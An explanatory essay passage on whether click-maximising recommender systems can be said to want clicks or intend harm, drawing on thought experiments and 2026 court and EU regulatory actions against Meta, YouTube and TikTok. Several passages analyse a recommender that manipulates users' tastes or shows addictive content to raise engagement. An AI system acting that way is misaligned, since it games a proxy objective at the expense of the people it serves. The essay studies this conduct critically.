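|---|---|---|---|
| It acts as if it valued clicks | Yes, the next click | Yes, clicks on this visit | Yes, total clicks |
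| It wants clicks | Doubtful | Possible, if it keeps finding ways to get them | More plausible, on the same condition |
| It intends to change tastes | No | Only if the change pays off within the visit | Yes in the first example, otherwise it depends on tests |
| It intends harm | No | Only if harm brings clicks within the visit | Only if harm is a means to more clicks |

The mildest claim, that the recommender values clicks, predicts nothing until we specify a time span. If a planner shows new users item B when they are more likely to click on item A, that is evidence against the claim that it values the next click, but consistent with it valuing total clicks.

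It remains doubtful whether the ranker wants anything, because its click estimates already predict every ranking. The planner could provide better evidence. If engineers removed B from the catalogue and the planner found another item that built up a taste that led to more clicks, we could have predicted this from the claim that it wants clicks, but not from a list of its old habits. A planner that had merely memorised "show newcomers B" would fail this test, which would make it a poor candidate for intending anything about newcomers' tastes.

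### Why maximising clicks settles nothing about harm

The numbers in the first example fit at least three stories about item B:

- B is a chess course, dull at first and absorbing later.
- B is celebrity gossip that keeps people up at night, although they would click it just as often if they slept well.
- B is gossip that people click because they are too tired to stop, so the lost sleep is what raises the probability to 0.7.

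The planner shows B in all three stories, and the click log looks the same. Suppose an experimenter makes sure users get enough sleep. In the second story, the planner keeps showing B, so the lost sleep was a side effect. In the third, B's click probability falls back to 0.4 and the planner returns to A, so the lost sleep was a means to clicks. In the chess story, there may be no harm, even though the planner deliberately changes what people like.

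"It maximises clicks" therefore can't support the claim that a feed intends harm. It doesn't show that the feed is harmless either, because users lose the same sleep in the second story as in the third. If the first click probability were 0.55, even the one-step learner would show B, and users would lose that sleep. Even oblique intent would be hard to show, because it requires foresight and a system that predicts only clicks doesn't predict lost sleep.

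In an example from Ward and colleagues, some users like comedy and others like drama, and all of them will watch either their favourite genre or addictive content. A recommender that maximises watch time does equally well with a helpful policy of matching people's tastes or a manipulative one of showing everyone addictive content. It intends people to watch under either policy. If users could resist the addictive content, only matching their tastes would maximise watch time.

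A recommender's effects also depend on who uses it. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) ran the same engagement-maximising recommender on different groups of simulated users. Those who found most of the content addictive mostly fell into compulsive use, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform. The recommender's objective was the same for both groups, and whether clicks are a good sign for a particular group's welfare is a separate question.

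### What the makers intended

Even if the planner intends to change people's tastes, its engineers may never have thought about doing so. Conversely, a company that sets out to turn newcomers into gossip readers can do it with a ranker that optimizes only for the next click.

In the main court case of 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered the conduct of Meta and YouTube. On 25 March, it found them liable for harm to a young woman who had used their services since childhood. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury decided that the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, knew the platforms could harm minors, and had failed to give adequate warning. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud".

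Jurors had seen internal Meta documents. One, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." (This was a civil case, so the verdict was about liability, not guilt.) Another document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

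The sentence about tweens states a means and an end, so it is direct evidence that someone at Meta intended to attract children in order to keep them as teenagers. The figure for 11-year-olds is evidence of what the company knew. Neither shows that anyone at Meta wanted children to become ill. The finding of "malice, oppression or fraud" doesn't show this either, because any one of the three is enough for it.

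The engagement objective mattered in this case as part of a product that people had designed. The plaintiff blamed recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications. Her case focused on design because US law protects internet companies from liability for what others post. None of the reported findings attributes an intention to an algorithm.

Both companies deny the claims behind the verdict. Meta argues that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and the companies had appealed by mid-July (KOGO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

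European regulators have relied less on intent. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It said features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". On that view, a harmful side effect can be enough to breach the Act.

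In November the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's recommender itself in breach of the Digital Services Act over the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps showing someone more of the same harmful material (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials described the action as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission found that the company had not analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. As in Los Angeles, this is evidence of what a company knew. TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, and the Commission has not yet made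 a final decision.

The Commission's main complaint about the algorithm is that the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. All three designs would behave like this. A ranker would do it because past clicks predict future ones, and a planner might do it to strengthen the user's taste for those videos. The behavior therefore doesn't show whether TikTok's system intends to change anyone.

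The difference between a ranker and a planner could still matter for the remedy. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and give more weight to what users explicitly ask for. In a ranker, removing viewing time would stop the feed from treating a long, unhappy look at a video as a reason to show another. A planner still rewarded for likes or return visits might find other ways to hold the same users' attention, so regulators would need to test the feed again after the change.
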